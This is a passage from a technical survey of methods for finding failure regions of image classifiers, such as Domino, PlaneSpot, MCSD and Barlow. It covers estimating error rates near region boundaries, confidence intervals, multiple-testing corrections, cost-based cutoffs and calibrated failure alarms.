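Such a large exponent makes more sense in many dimensions. Domino usually reduces the embedding to 128 coordinates, and each one adds evidence about which slice an image belongs to. The squared distance from an image to its own slice's centre, in units of the slice's spread, averages 128 and typically varies by about 16. For the misclassified image above, the prediction counts as much as a difference of 3.6 in squared distance when γ is 1, and 36 when γ is 10. When γ is 1, position would usually outweigh the prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simpler approach. They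 added the loss to the embedding as one more coordinate and clustered as usual, but this often failed to find the weak slices.

Position alone also produces weights close to 0 or 1. If two slices have the same spread and their centres are one standard deviation apart in each of the 128 coordinates, membership in one slice rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over just 3% of the distance between the centres. The band is this narrow because there are so many coordinates, and it would be just as narrow if the classifier's error rate changed gradually from one centre to the other.

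When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from ordinary k-means clusters, the slices mixed errors with correct answers, so they instead start each slice with images that share one true label and one predicted label, plus a small contribution from all other images. They fit 25 slices and rank them by the difference between the proportions of true and predicted labels, summed over the classes.

That ranking can miss a slice whose errors cancel out. If half the people in a slice are blond and the classifier mislabels everyone, half the true labels and half the predictions are "blond," so the slice scores 0, the same as if every answer were right. Starting with pure slices and using a high γ make such a mixture unlikely, but only by splitting the two kinds of error into separate slices.

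### Does one slice have one error rate?

Domino assumes that an image's position, label and prediction are independent of one another within a slice. For images of one true class, the classifier is therefore as likely to be wrong at the slice's centre as at its edge. Because each slice has a single error rate, Domino can produce a gradual boundary only by blending slices. If an image's position makes it equally likely to belong to a slice with a 60% error rate and one with a 10% error rate, the implied local error rate is 35%.

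On the gradual curve used earlier, the error rate climbs from 42.5% at position 5 to 79.5% at position 10. A slice covering positions 5 to 10 evenly would assign every image in it the average error rate, about 70%. That estimate would be too high for images near the edge of the region and too low for those deep inside it.

An auditor can check the assumption by sorting the images in a slice by distance from its centre and comparing error rates in the inner and outer halves. For instance, the slice from 5 to 9 on the line contains three errors, all in the three central positions. If errors were independent of position, this would happen one time in ten. Five images are too few to reject the assumption, but a few hundred would make the test useful. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they enlarged their slice of blond people, which suggests that many large slices would fail the test.

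Domino's memberships are therefore probabilities of belonging to a group that the model itself has defined. When γ is not 1, they are only loosely probabilities, because the formula counts the same evidence several times.

### PlaneSpot: confidence as an extra coordinate

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* introduced PlaneSpot. For the images of one true class, PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's hidden-layer representations to two dimensions, using a method designed to keep neighbours together. It then scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third coordinate, which is the probability the classifier gave to the true class multiplied by a constant *a*.

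Two images at the same spot on the map now separate if the classifier was confident about both but wrong about one. If it gave the true class a probability of 0.95 for one image and 0.05 for the other, they end up 0.9a apart. Images that the classifier got barely right and barely wrong stay mixed, as they do with influence embeddings.

In tuning tests with artificial images, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted weaknesses with a at 0, 95% with a at 0.025, and slightly fewer at larger values. At 0.025, a confident error and a confident success are only about 2% of the map's width apart.

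The clustering step probably explains this. Like Domino, it fits a mixture of normal distributions, which measures distance relative to each cluster's spread. If the probabilities within a cluster have a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.9 is nine standard deviations, whatever the constant a is. If the model can fit each cluster's spread freely, a should mainly affect how the fit starts, and including the confidence at all matters more than its exact weight.

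PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with a standard formula that rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 10, so it ranks above a cluster of nine images that are all misclassified, which scores 9. A large cluster can therefore rank high even if the model classifies many of its images correctly.

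The mixture model computes each image's probability of belonging to each cluster, but the method returns the clusters as plain sets of images. Anyone who wants graded weights has to keep these probabilities, which would describe how well an image fits a cluster of images with similar positions and similar confidence.

A flat map also lets people draw the boundaries themselves. On several large image collections, known weaknesses were separated on the map, but many formed small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to find. The paper suggests letting a person refine the boundaries, since people also know which images belong together.

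### Failure directions: distance from a plane

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) look for a plane in CLIP's embedding space that separates each class's correctly classified images from its misclassified ones. The failure direction is perpendicular to this plane.

They find the plane with a linear support vector machine. Let cᵢ be +1 if the classifier got image i right and −1 if it got it wrong. The algorithm chooses a list of numbers v and a constant b to minimise

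½|v|² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(v·xᵢ + b))

The sum penalises images that are on the wrong side of the plane or too close to it. The first term favours a wide gap between the two groups, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The score of an image, h(x) = v·x + b, is proportional to its signed distance from the plane, positive on the correct side and negative on the failing side.

Running this method within one class in the classifier's own last hidden layer would mostly rediscover the decision boundary, which is one reason to use CLIP instead. Jain and colleagues add that a network may memorise the few older women in its training set and then embed them far from the older women in the test set.

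The score seems to track difficulty. In one experiment, the CLIP embedding of "a photo of a cat" was rotated a little towards the failing side and used to generate pictures, which showed white cats on grass. Across ten classes, the classifier did worse on pictures made this way than on pictures made by rotating the embeddings in the opposite direction.

A score of 0 tends to mark a local error rate near the class's overall error rate, rather than 50%. Errors are usually rare, so the algorithm gives each one extra weight to balance them against the correct images. If the classifier gets 10% of a class wrong, each error counts as much as nine correct images. The plane, where the score is 0, then tends to fall where the weighted errors and correct images balance, at a local error rate of about 10%.

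For example, among chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), the classifier got 12.6% wrong, but the method flagged 28.1% as likely errors. At least 55% of the flagged images were therefore classified correctly, even if the method caught every error. About 60% of the flagged images came from the front-to-back view, often used for patients too ill to stand, compared with 38% of the whole class. Calculated from the published percentages, the error rate was about 18% for that view and 9% for the rest, so the classifier still got most front-to-back X-rays right.

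### What the separator's accuracy measures

Jain and colleagues measure the strength of a failure pattern by how well the plane sorts images not used to fit it. They use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors and the share of correctly classified images that fall on the proper side, so guessing scores 50%. The score was higher for classifiers trained on data with a stronger link between age and gender.

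The images have to be new because, in 512 dimensions, a plane can separate almost any 513 images perfectly, whatever their labels.

A gradual boundary lowers the score because no plane can fully separate misclassified images from correctly classified ones where the two are mixed. With images spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best separator scores about 78% on the gradual curve from earlier and 87% on the steep one. But a sharp edge also gives 78% if the classifier gets 5% of images wrong on one side and 50% on the other. The score measures how separable the errors are, so it doesn't show whether the mixing happens at the edge or throughout the region.

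The shape of the failure region also matters. If a classifier fails on photographs that are too dark and on others that are too bright, the two groups may lie on opposite sides of the easy images, and a single plane cannot separate both groups from the easy images. The method finds one direction per class, and Jain and colleagues leave separating several failure patterns to future work.

Unlike closeness to a centre, distance from a plane also keeps growing as an image moves further into the failing side. If the separator on the ten-image line is at 5.5, the correctly classified image at 9 is deeper on the failing side than the misclassified image at 6. An image at 50 would get an even more extreme score, although nobody has tested the classifier near there.

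### MCSD: choosing a connected group

MCSD, the method of Yu and colleagues, begins with a graph that links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if image j is among the neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The method gives each of the n images a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximise Σᵢ mᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢmⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ mᵢ ≤ αn

The first sum rewards high loss, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards choosing images that are linked to one another. The limit α sets the slice size at 5% of the images in small data sets and 1% in larger ones. After solving the problem, the method keeps the αn images with the largest weights.

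Suppose each image on the ten-image line is linked to its two nearest neighbours, and the weights can total 5. Choosing all five errors gives a loss of 5 and five links among the chosen images, while choosing positions 6 to 10 gives a loss of 4 and nine links. The second choice scores higher whenever λ is above 0.25, so the correct image at 9 gets a weight of 1 and the error at 4 gets 0.

Correctly classified images can also enter the slice this way in real data. With λ at 1, such an image adds 20 to the total through its links alone if its ten neighbours are all in the slice and it is a neighbour of ten members. An isolated error to which the classifier gave a true-class probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and adds only that much. When Yu and colleagues raised λ from 0.8 to 3 for blond people, the classifier's accuracy on the resulting slice rose from 18% to 45%.

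The links also influence where a slice's boundary falls. Every image has exactly ten outgoing links, so a slice of 150 images has 1,500, each ending either inside or outside the slice. Yu and colleagues prove that rewarding the links that stay inside is therefore the same as penalising those that leave. This favours boundaries that run through gaps between clusters of images, even if the error rate changes somewhere else.

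### Are weights between 0 and 1 a sign of fuzziness?

Yu and colleagues allow fractional weights only because they make the problem easier to solve. In an appendix, they argue that some best solution uses only weights of 0 and 1 if αn is a whole number and the images can be ordered so that no two consecutive images are linked. With thousands of images and ten links each, such an order should be easy to find.

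The proof goes through this list, shifting weight between each image that has a fractional weight and the next image while keeping their sum the same. Because the two are not linked, the total changes in a straight line as the weight moves. A straight line that is highest partway along must be flat, so the weight can move until the first image reaches 0 or 1 without lowering the total. Repeating this down the list leaves only whole weights.

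The argument doesn't cover the case where the next image already has a weight of 0 or 1. Weight can then move in only one direction, so the current solution is at the end of the line, not in the middle, and the line need not be flat.

An example with four images disproves the claim. Let A and B be each other's nearest neighbours, and C and D likewise, with one link from each image. A and B have a loss of 1, C and D have a loss of 0, λ is 1, and the total weight may be at most 1. The order A, C, B, D meets the assumption. Giving A all the weight scores 1, which is the best possible score using only weights of 0 and 1. Splitting the weight equally between A and B keeps the loss term at 1 and adds 0.5 for the links, for a total of 1.5.

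A slightly weaker result still holds without the list. If two unlinked images both have fractional weights, weight can move between them in either direction, so the original argument applies to them. Repeating the argument gives a best solution in which all the images with fractional weights are linked to one another. With ten links per image, at most 21 images can all be linked to one another, so at most 21 weights would need to be fractional in the slice of about 150 blond people.

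In the four-image example, the classifier fails equally badly on A and B, and each gets a weight of 0.5 only because the limit allows one image's worth of weight. These fractional weights therefore don't indicate doubt about whether the images belong in the failure region. An image can also have a weight of 1 without being misclassified, as the correctly classified image at position 9 shows.

To rank new test images, Yu and colleagues train a small network to tell selected images from unselected ones by their embeddings, and use its output, between 0 and 1, as a second score. This score can change gradually across embedding space, but it estimates whether MCSD would have selected an image, not whether the classifier gets it wrong.

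### Barlow: rules with thresholds

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach. Its method, Barlow, describes failures with rules such as "this feature is below 0.36". The features come from the last hidden layer of a separate network trained to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. Individual features in such a network are easier to interpret, because altering an image to increase one of them tends to produce a recognisable change.

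Barlow analyses one class at a time. It picks the 20 features that are most informative about whether the classifier fails, then builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images by whether a feature is above or below a threshold. The trees have at most three levels so people can follow the rules. In the main tests, a final group of images counted as a failure pattern if its error rate was at least 10 percentage points above the class average and it contained more than a fifth of the class's errors.

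The classifier's error rate on ImageNet pictures of purses was 31% overall. Among pictures where a feature that seems to respond to buckles was below 0.3641, the rate was 42%, and these pictures accounted for 64% of all the errors. The error rate above the threshold was therefore about 21%. Purses with feature values of 0.363 and 0.365 may look identical, but the threshold puts them in groups whose error rates differ by a factor of two.

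The group below the threshold also contains more successes than failures. If the class has about 1,300 images, the classifier got roughly 360 of the 615 in that group right. An ordinary decision tree would predict "correct" for the whole group and so find no failures. Singla and colleagues accept this because their rules are meant to explain errors to engineers rather than predict them. They rank groups by error rate multiplied by the share of errors covered, which within one class gives the same order as PlaneSpot's ranking.

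A threshold rule allows for a mix of correct and failing images on each side of the threshold, but it assigns each side a single error rate and does not show how the rate changes between them. Three levels of splits allow at most eight different rates, so a gradual boundary becomes a few large steps. However, an engineer can check exactly why an image is inside the group, which is much harder with a membership of 0.56.

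### A correct image surrounded by errors

The methods differ most clearly in how they treat an image that the classifier gets right in the middle of images it gets wrong.

| Method | What the score or rule measures | Treatment of the correct image |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Closeness to a centre | Same weight as an error at the same distance |
| Domino | Fit to a group by position, label and prediction | Weight near 0 if γ is high enough to outweigh position |
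| PlaneSpot | Fit to a cluster by position and confidence | Separated if the classifier was confident, kept if it was barely right |
| Failure directions | Signed distance from a plane | Same score as an error at the same position |
| MCSD | Selection into a linked group with high loss | Selected if it has enough links to the group |
| Barlow | Which side of each threshold the image is on | Same group and error rate as its neighbours |

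The correct image at position 9 on the line has errors on both sides. Spotlight, centred at 7, gives it a weight of 0.56, and MCSD gives it a weight of 1. It lies 3.5 units into the failing side of the separator at 5.5. A one-level Barlow tree would split the line between 3 and 4 and put the image in a group with a 71% error rate. Domino gives it a weight of almost 0 in the error slice if γ is 10 and Domino starts with one slice of errors and one of correct images.

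In real embeddings, Domino is less strict than that. In Yu and colleagues' test, the classifier correctly classified 35% of the images in Domino's slice of blond people. The images' positions in the embedding space may have outweighed the classifier's predictions, or it may be that the test images were scored without those predictions.

Keeping correctly classified images out of a failure region can make it easier for a person to see what the errors have in common. But those images are needed to estimate how likely the classifier is to get the next photograph wrong. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* gives the example of a classifier that gets 90% of images of zebras with people right. A method that returned only the other 10% could convince an auditor that the classifier fails on all such images.

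## How to estimate the error rate near the boundary and choose a cutoff

To estimate how often a classifier fails on a kind of image, an auditor has to count the images it classifies correctly as well as the errors. If it misclassifies 10% of the photographs of zebras with people and also 10% of its other images, it has no particular trouble with zebras and people.

### Adding correct images to a group of errors

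In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) do this for object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as cars. Their system embeds each detection with its surroundings, then clusters only the mistakes (false detections and missed objects), leaving out isolated ones. For each cluster, it averages the distance from each mistake to the nearest other mistake. It then adds a correct detection to the cluster if the detection's distance to the nearest mistake is smaller than that average.

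On the line of ten images, the errors are at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Their nearest-neighbour distances average 1.4, so the correct images at 3, 5 and 9 join the group. The group's error rate is then 5/8, or 62.5%. If the clustering step had dropped the errors at 4 and 10 as isolated, the average distance would have been 1. The correct images at 5 and 9 are exactly 1 away from the nearest remaining error, so they would have stayed out, and the error rate would have been 100%.

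The rule also leaves out many correct images that lie among the errors. If the errors lie at random in m dimensions, a correct image inside the group joins it with probability

1 − exp(−Γ(1 + 1/m)^m)

where Γ is the gamma function. This is 63% on a line, 54% in a plane and 46% in ten dimensions. The density of the errors cancels out, so dense and sparse groups lose the same share. In ten dimensions, a region with 30 errors and 70 correct images would keep about 32 of the correct ones, and its error rate would appear to be 48% instead of 30%.

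The density of the errors affects how far the group extends beyond them. If the errors are on average 0.1 from their nearest neighbours, the group includes correct images up to 0.1 beyond its outermost errors. If the average is 2, the group extends 2 beyond them and may include many easy images. Near-duplicates make the group too small. If ten errors are five pairs of almost identical video frames, their average nearest-neighbour distance is close to 0, so the group can include hardly any correct images, even if many lie between the pairs.

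### Estimating the error rate from neighbours

Another approach is to fix the number of neighbours and count the errors among them. Let eᵢ be 1 if the classifier got image i wrong and 0 if it got it right. The nearest-neighbour estimate of the local error rate at a position z is

r̂(z) = (1/k) Σ eᵢ, summed over the k images nearest to z

A kernel estimate uses weights that fall with distance:

r̂(z) = Σ K(dᵢ/h) eᵢ / Σ K(dᵢ/h)

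Here dᵢ is the distance from z to image i, K is a function that is largest at 0, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall. (The weighted error of 0.714 that Spotlight computed around position 7 is a kernel estimate at that one position.)

With k = 5, the nearest-neighbour estimates at positions 3 to 8 on the line are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. They mostly rise from left to right, as they would across a gradual boundary, but a sharp boundary would produce a similar pattern. If the classifier had got positions 1 to 5 right and 6 to 10 wrong, the estimates at positions 4 to 8 would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, because each five-image window near the edge mixes images from both sides.

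Changing the window size helps to distinguish a sharp edge from a gradual boundary. With the sharp edge, a three-image window gives estimates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 at positions 4 to 7, so the apparent boundary narrows as the window shrinks, while a gradual boundary would stay wide.

For evenly spread images, we can calculate the blurring by treating the slope of the error curve as a distribution. Its observed variance is the true variance plus the window's variance, which is the window's width squared divided by 12. A window 5 units wide therefore has a standard deviation of 1.44. It increases the standard deviation of the gradual curve used earlier (w = 1) from 1.81 to 2.32, which is 28% too wide. It increases that of the steep curve (w = 0.1) from 0.18 to 1.45, which is eight times its true value.

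A narrow window avoids blurring but contains few images, so its estimate depends more on luck. Take position 3 on the gradual curve, where the true error rate is 13.9%, with 100 images spread between 0 and 10:

| Images in the window | Average estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.2% | 11 points |
| 20 | 14.9% | 8 points |
| 40 | 17.7% | 6 points |
| 60 | 21.3% | 5 points |

The 40-image window has the smallest combined error of the four. The 60-image window gives steadier estimates, but with a cutoff of 0.2 it would usually place position 3 wrongly inside the failure region.

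The choice is harder in a real embedding, where even the nearest 25 images may be far away. An auditor can instead sort the images by a single number, such as a membership weight, and slide the window along the sorted list. Each window then contains images with similar values, but its estimate averages over images that may lie far apart in the embedding.

### Failing, passing and undecided

Suppose the classifier got 10 of an image's 25 neighbours wrong. The estimate is 0.4, but so few images leave a lot of room for chance. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

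(p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

where p is the observed share of errors, n is the number of neighbours, and c is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 errors in 25, it runs from 0.23 to 0.59. For 40 in 100, it runs from 0.31 to 0.50. The interval covers only chance, so an estimate that a wide window has blurred can be wrong by more than the interval suggests.

If the cutoff is 0.3, the first interval contains it, so 25 neighbours are not enough to say whether the image is in the failure region. Researchers in other fields handle this with level-set estimation, which aims to find where an unknown quantity is above or below a threshold with as few measurements as possible, for example where the quality of a silicon ingot is too low. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule. A point goes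 into the upper set if its whole confidence interval is above the threshold, the lower set if the whole interval is below it, and an undetermined set otherwise. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) applies a similar rule to the probability that a dose of a cancer drug causes a serious toxic effect.

For a failure region with a cutoff of 0.3, the rule works out as follows:

| Neighbours | Passing | Undecided | Failing |
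|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 to 3 errors | 4 to 11 | 12 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 21 errors | 22 to 38 | 39 or more |

If the observed shares matched the gradual curve exactly, the undecided zone would run from 2.73 to 5.30 with 25 neighbours and from 3.70 to 4.81 with 100. On the steep curve it would be a tenth as wide, leaving aside the blur from the window. A gradual boundary therefore leaves more images undecided, but the undecided zone is not the boundary. More test images would shrink it towards a single point, 4.31 on the gradual curve, while the error rate would go on changing just as slowly around that point. (Of the three things that people call fuzzy, this one is a lack of knowledge.)

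Classifying an image takes more data the closer the true error rate around it is to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.30, about 81 neighbours give an even chance of a verdict if the true rate is 0.40, but it takes about 2,000 if the true rate is 0.32. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that a search that always measures the most doubtful point can keep measuring the same one. They set a margin around the threshold and stop investigating points whose true value probably lies within it. According to *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), a large enough budget leaves only points close to the threshold unclassified. An auditor could likewise find or generate more images for the undecided zone, label them, and settle for "about 0.3" once the interval is narrow enough.

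### A guarantee for a whole region

A 95% interval for each image does not give 95% confidence in a whole region, because a region can contain thousands of images and some of their intervals will be wrong. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2025) addresses confidence in a whole group, for patients instead of images. Its method selects a group so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every kind of patient in it has an expected response above a target. The same approach can produce a second, larger group that contains everyone above the target with the same confidence. For a classifier, the images in the second group but not the first would form an undecided zone for the region as a whole.

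A guarantee about the group's average would be weaker, because patients far above the target can offset others below it. Similarly, high error rates deep inside a slice can offset low ones near its edge.

The guarantee is impossible without assumptions. *Optimal subgroup selection* (2021) proves that assuming the rate changes smoothly, with a limit on its slope, isn't enough. Any method that guarantees 95% confidence for all such curves must return an empty region at least 95% of the time. *Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023) assumes instead that the rate never falls as any coordinate rises. That is hard to believe for all 512 coordinates of a CLIP embedding. It is more plausible for a single score built to track failure, such as distance from a separating plane, though an auditor should still check it.

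### Checking a region on new images

Suppose a classifier gets 20% of images wrong everywhere in the embedding space, so it has no failure region. An algorithm divides 2,500 test images into 100 clusters of 25 without looking at the errors. A given cluster has only a 1.7% chance of containing ten or more errors, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 100 does. That cluster would look like a region with an error rate of 40% or more, but the classifier would get only about five of 25 new images from the same place wrong.

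Methods that use the errors to shape their groups can produce such false regions even more easily. Statisticians call this a post-selection problem, because the same data both suggest the region and appear to confirm it. Müller and colleagues quote Senn and Harrell, who compare it to a gambler writing "first past the post" on the betting slip instead of naming a horse.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, checked Domino's groups on new images. Domino clustered ImageNet photographs of six kinds of object, including bananas and brooms, and two captioning methods described the clusters. For each description that made sense, the researchers collected 50 matching photographs from an internet collection of five billion and tested two classifiers on them. They did the same for topics found with their own tool, AdaVision, in which a person types a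 description, marks the failures among the pictures it retrieves, and refines the description as more arrive. The failure rates were:

| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "a photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Original ImageNet photographs | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

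Gao and colleagues conclude that models fail on Domino's groups at close to the ordinary rate. ViT-H/14 had a failure rate of 10% on one description, of a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom. The ImageNet row makes Domino look slightly worse than it should, because an answer that names another object in the picture can count as wrong on ImageNet. ViT-H/14 failed about six times as often on Domino's groups as on plain photographs, but it still got more than 90% of the groups' images right, a higher accuracy than most readers would expect from a cluster of errors.

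This experiment tested descriptions of failure regions. A region can still have a high error rate on new images even if its description is bad, so the two need separate checks. To check the region, an auditor embeds new images, selects those that fall inside it, and counts the errors. To check the description, the auditor collects images that match it.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), fifteen computer science students looked at groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and at random sets of errors, and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then tested the model on new pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino,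 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group was coherent. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods select the images in a group that the model gets wrong and leave out the rest, as in the zebra problem.

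Holding images back makes the estimate of the error rate less precise. If a region contains 100 test images and an auditor uses half of them to find it, an error rate of 40% among the other 50 has a confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for all 100. The held-back images also have to differ from the ones used in the search. A random split of a dataset with many duplicates, such as CelebA with its thousands of duplicate faces, or of frames from one video, puts copies of the same picture in both groups. The check then partly reuses the images used to find the region.

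### Testing many regions

If an auditor tests many regions, some may show high error rates by chance, even on new images. For each region, the auditor can calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as many errors as the auditor found if the region were no worse than average. Ten errors in 25 images, where the average error rate is 20%, gives a p-value of 0.017. One such result among 100 regions could easily be due to chance.

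The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 100 regions the threshold becomes 0.0005, and a region needs 13 errors in 25 to be flagged. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many real failure regions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni's. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank, and accepts every region up to and including that one. Suppose five regions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.40. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first four regions, whereas Bonferroni's would accept only the first. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted regions are false.

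Neither correction can replace testing on new images. A search that shapes its regions around the errors in effect tests a huge number of possible regions before it returns a few, and nobody knows how many to correct for.

### Looking for a trend

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that error rates differ too much between kinds of failure for one fixed cutoff to suit them all, and that a high rate may only reflect bad grouping. The paper's method tests whether errors become more common as images fit a description better, a pattern one would also expect across a gradual boundary.

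The method uses a language model to generate descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision–language model then scores how well each object matches the description, from 0 to 1, based on its probabilities of "yes" and "no". The method sorts the objects that score above 0.5 by score, slides a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

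In Zhang and colleagues' examples, false detections caused by dumpsters that look like trucks passed the trend test. Very distant cars failed it because their errors followed no consistent trend. There were too few cars hidden by trees to tell whether they passed. Across a range of settings, the trend test's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 3.7% higher than that of cutoffs on the error rate.

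Taking the steepest window makes the test easy to pass by chance, at least when the windows are small. If errors count as 0 or 1 and a window holds five evenly spaced scores between 0.5 and 1, the smallest possible positive slope is 0.8, four times the threshold. Even with a constant error rate of 30%, a third of such windows would slope upwards. A second version of the test, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5, is less likely to be passed by chance. It did about as well (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77), including after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

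The trend test can also miss a real failure region. If the classifier gets 80% of objects wrong at every score above 0.5, the error rate has no trend in that range, and the test could accept the description only because of noise. An auditor would do better to check both the error rate and the trend.

The test results come from GESD, a data set that the same team built from about 12,000 images. They pooled the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects. Three researchers defined 42 failure patterns, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. For every object outside the 42 patterns, the team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This makes scoring cleaner but removes every unexplained error around a failure pattern, so GESD cannot be used to test how well a method works when errors become less frequent gradually.

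### Pairing failures with nearby successes

To learn why errors stop at a boundary, an auditor can compare individual cases on either side of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *PROBELLM*. Their system generates questions with checkable answers, collects the ones a model gets wrong, and clusters them by question and type of mistake. It takes a few failures from the center of each cluster and several from the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. Another language model reads the central failures and the pairs, then describes what goes wrong and where the errors stop. The researchers use "boundary" as a diagnostic term, not to mean a classifier's decision boundary.

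The main experiments compare the whole system with other tools, so they don't isolate how much the pairs contribute. The claim that the technique would work for image classifiers is an inference. The closest image study is *What could go wrong?* by Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), which compares groups instead of single cases. It uses two confidence thresholds to sort images into easy, neutral and hard, then clusters the easy and hard ones separately with a version of CLIP. For each hard cluster, it finds the nearest easy cluster and looks for sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one. Leaving out the neutral images makes the contrast clearer, but those images may well be the closest to the boundary.

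A single pair of photographs would prove little, because the nearest success to a failing photograph of a blond man may differ from it in lighting, pose, background and much else. But a difference that recurs in many pairs would be informative. If the failing image were the darker one in 16 of 20 independent pairs, the probability of a count that high by chance would be 0.6%. An auditor would still need to estimate the error rate, since the pairs don't measure how common errors are.

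### Setting the cutoff from costs

The cutoff itself should depend on what the failure region is for. Suppose an auditor uses it to warn people not to trust the classifier. Let M be the cost of a missed failure and W the cost of a false warning. At a position with local error rate r, staying silent costs rM on average and warning costs (1 − r)W, so a warning is worthwhile when

r > W / (W + M)

If a missed failure and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a missed failure is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.01.

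This formula assumes that a justified warning prevents all the harm and costs nothing. Often, a person checks the image after a warning, which costs the same whether or not the classifier was right. If a check costs C and catches a share q of the errors, it pays when r is above C/(qM). For example, if a check costs $30 and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $1,000, the cutoff is 0.0375.

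How much a badly chosen cutoff costs depends on the width of the boundary. Suppose 1,000 images lie evenly between 0 and 10, a missed failure costs 9 and a false warning costs 1:

| Boundary | Cutoff | Missed failures | False warnings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (w = 1) | 0.1 | 16 | 355 | 504 |
| Gradual (w = 1) | 0.5 | 95 | 130 | 987 |
| Steep (w = 0.1) | 0.1 | 24 | 126 | 343 |
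| Steep (w = 0.1) | 0.5 | 32 | 103 | 392 |

Using 0.5 instead of 0.1 nearly doubles the cost when the boundary is gradual, but adds only 14% when it is steep.

The cutoff also affects whether more data would be worth collecting. For the image with 10 errors among 25 neighbours, the interval of 0.23 to 0.59 lies above a cutoff of 0.1, so the auditor can issue the warning without further testing. A cutoff of 0.5 falls inside the interval, so the auditor would need more data to settle the decision.

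### An alarm with guaranteed error rates

One can also train a program to predict failure from the embedding and choose an alarm threshold that keeps its overall mistakes within limits, without estimating a rate at every position. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built such a predictor for robots whose control model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, a small network takes the model's embeddings and scores how likely the robot is to fail. If the score crosses the threshold, the predictor raises an alarm, ideally before anything has gone wrong.

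The threshold has to meet two targets. The share of successful attempts that set off an alarm must be at most α, and the share of failures that set one off in time must be at least β. The calibration method, Learn then Test, runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold, using attempts that the network did not train on, and keeps the thresholds that pass after a correction for the number of tests. In this study, those thresholds meet both targets with at least 90% confidence.

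The method returns no threshold when none can be certified, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets. Certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 20% from 50 successful attempts allows no more than five false alarms, even when only one threshold is tested. When the method did return a threshold, that threshold always met both targets on new attempts at familiar tasks. A common alternative, which always returns a threshold, met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because only it could return no threshold in difficult runs.

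The formal guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble those used for calibration. On unfamiliar tasks, 40% to 86% of the certified runs met the false-alarm target, and 57% to 90% met the detection target. The alternative met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs.

With both rates under control, Podolinsky and colleagues can also say how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of all attempts fail, the probability that an alarm is justified is at least

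πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, that is 56% if 30% of attempts fail, but only 14% if 5% do.

The targets are averages over all successes and all failures, so they don't limit the error rate at any one place in the embedding. A predictor could meet both targets and still miss most of the failures near the edge of a failure region, if it catches enough of the ones deep inside.

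## How well tests measure performance at the boundary

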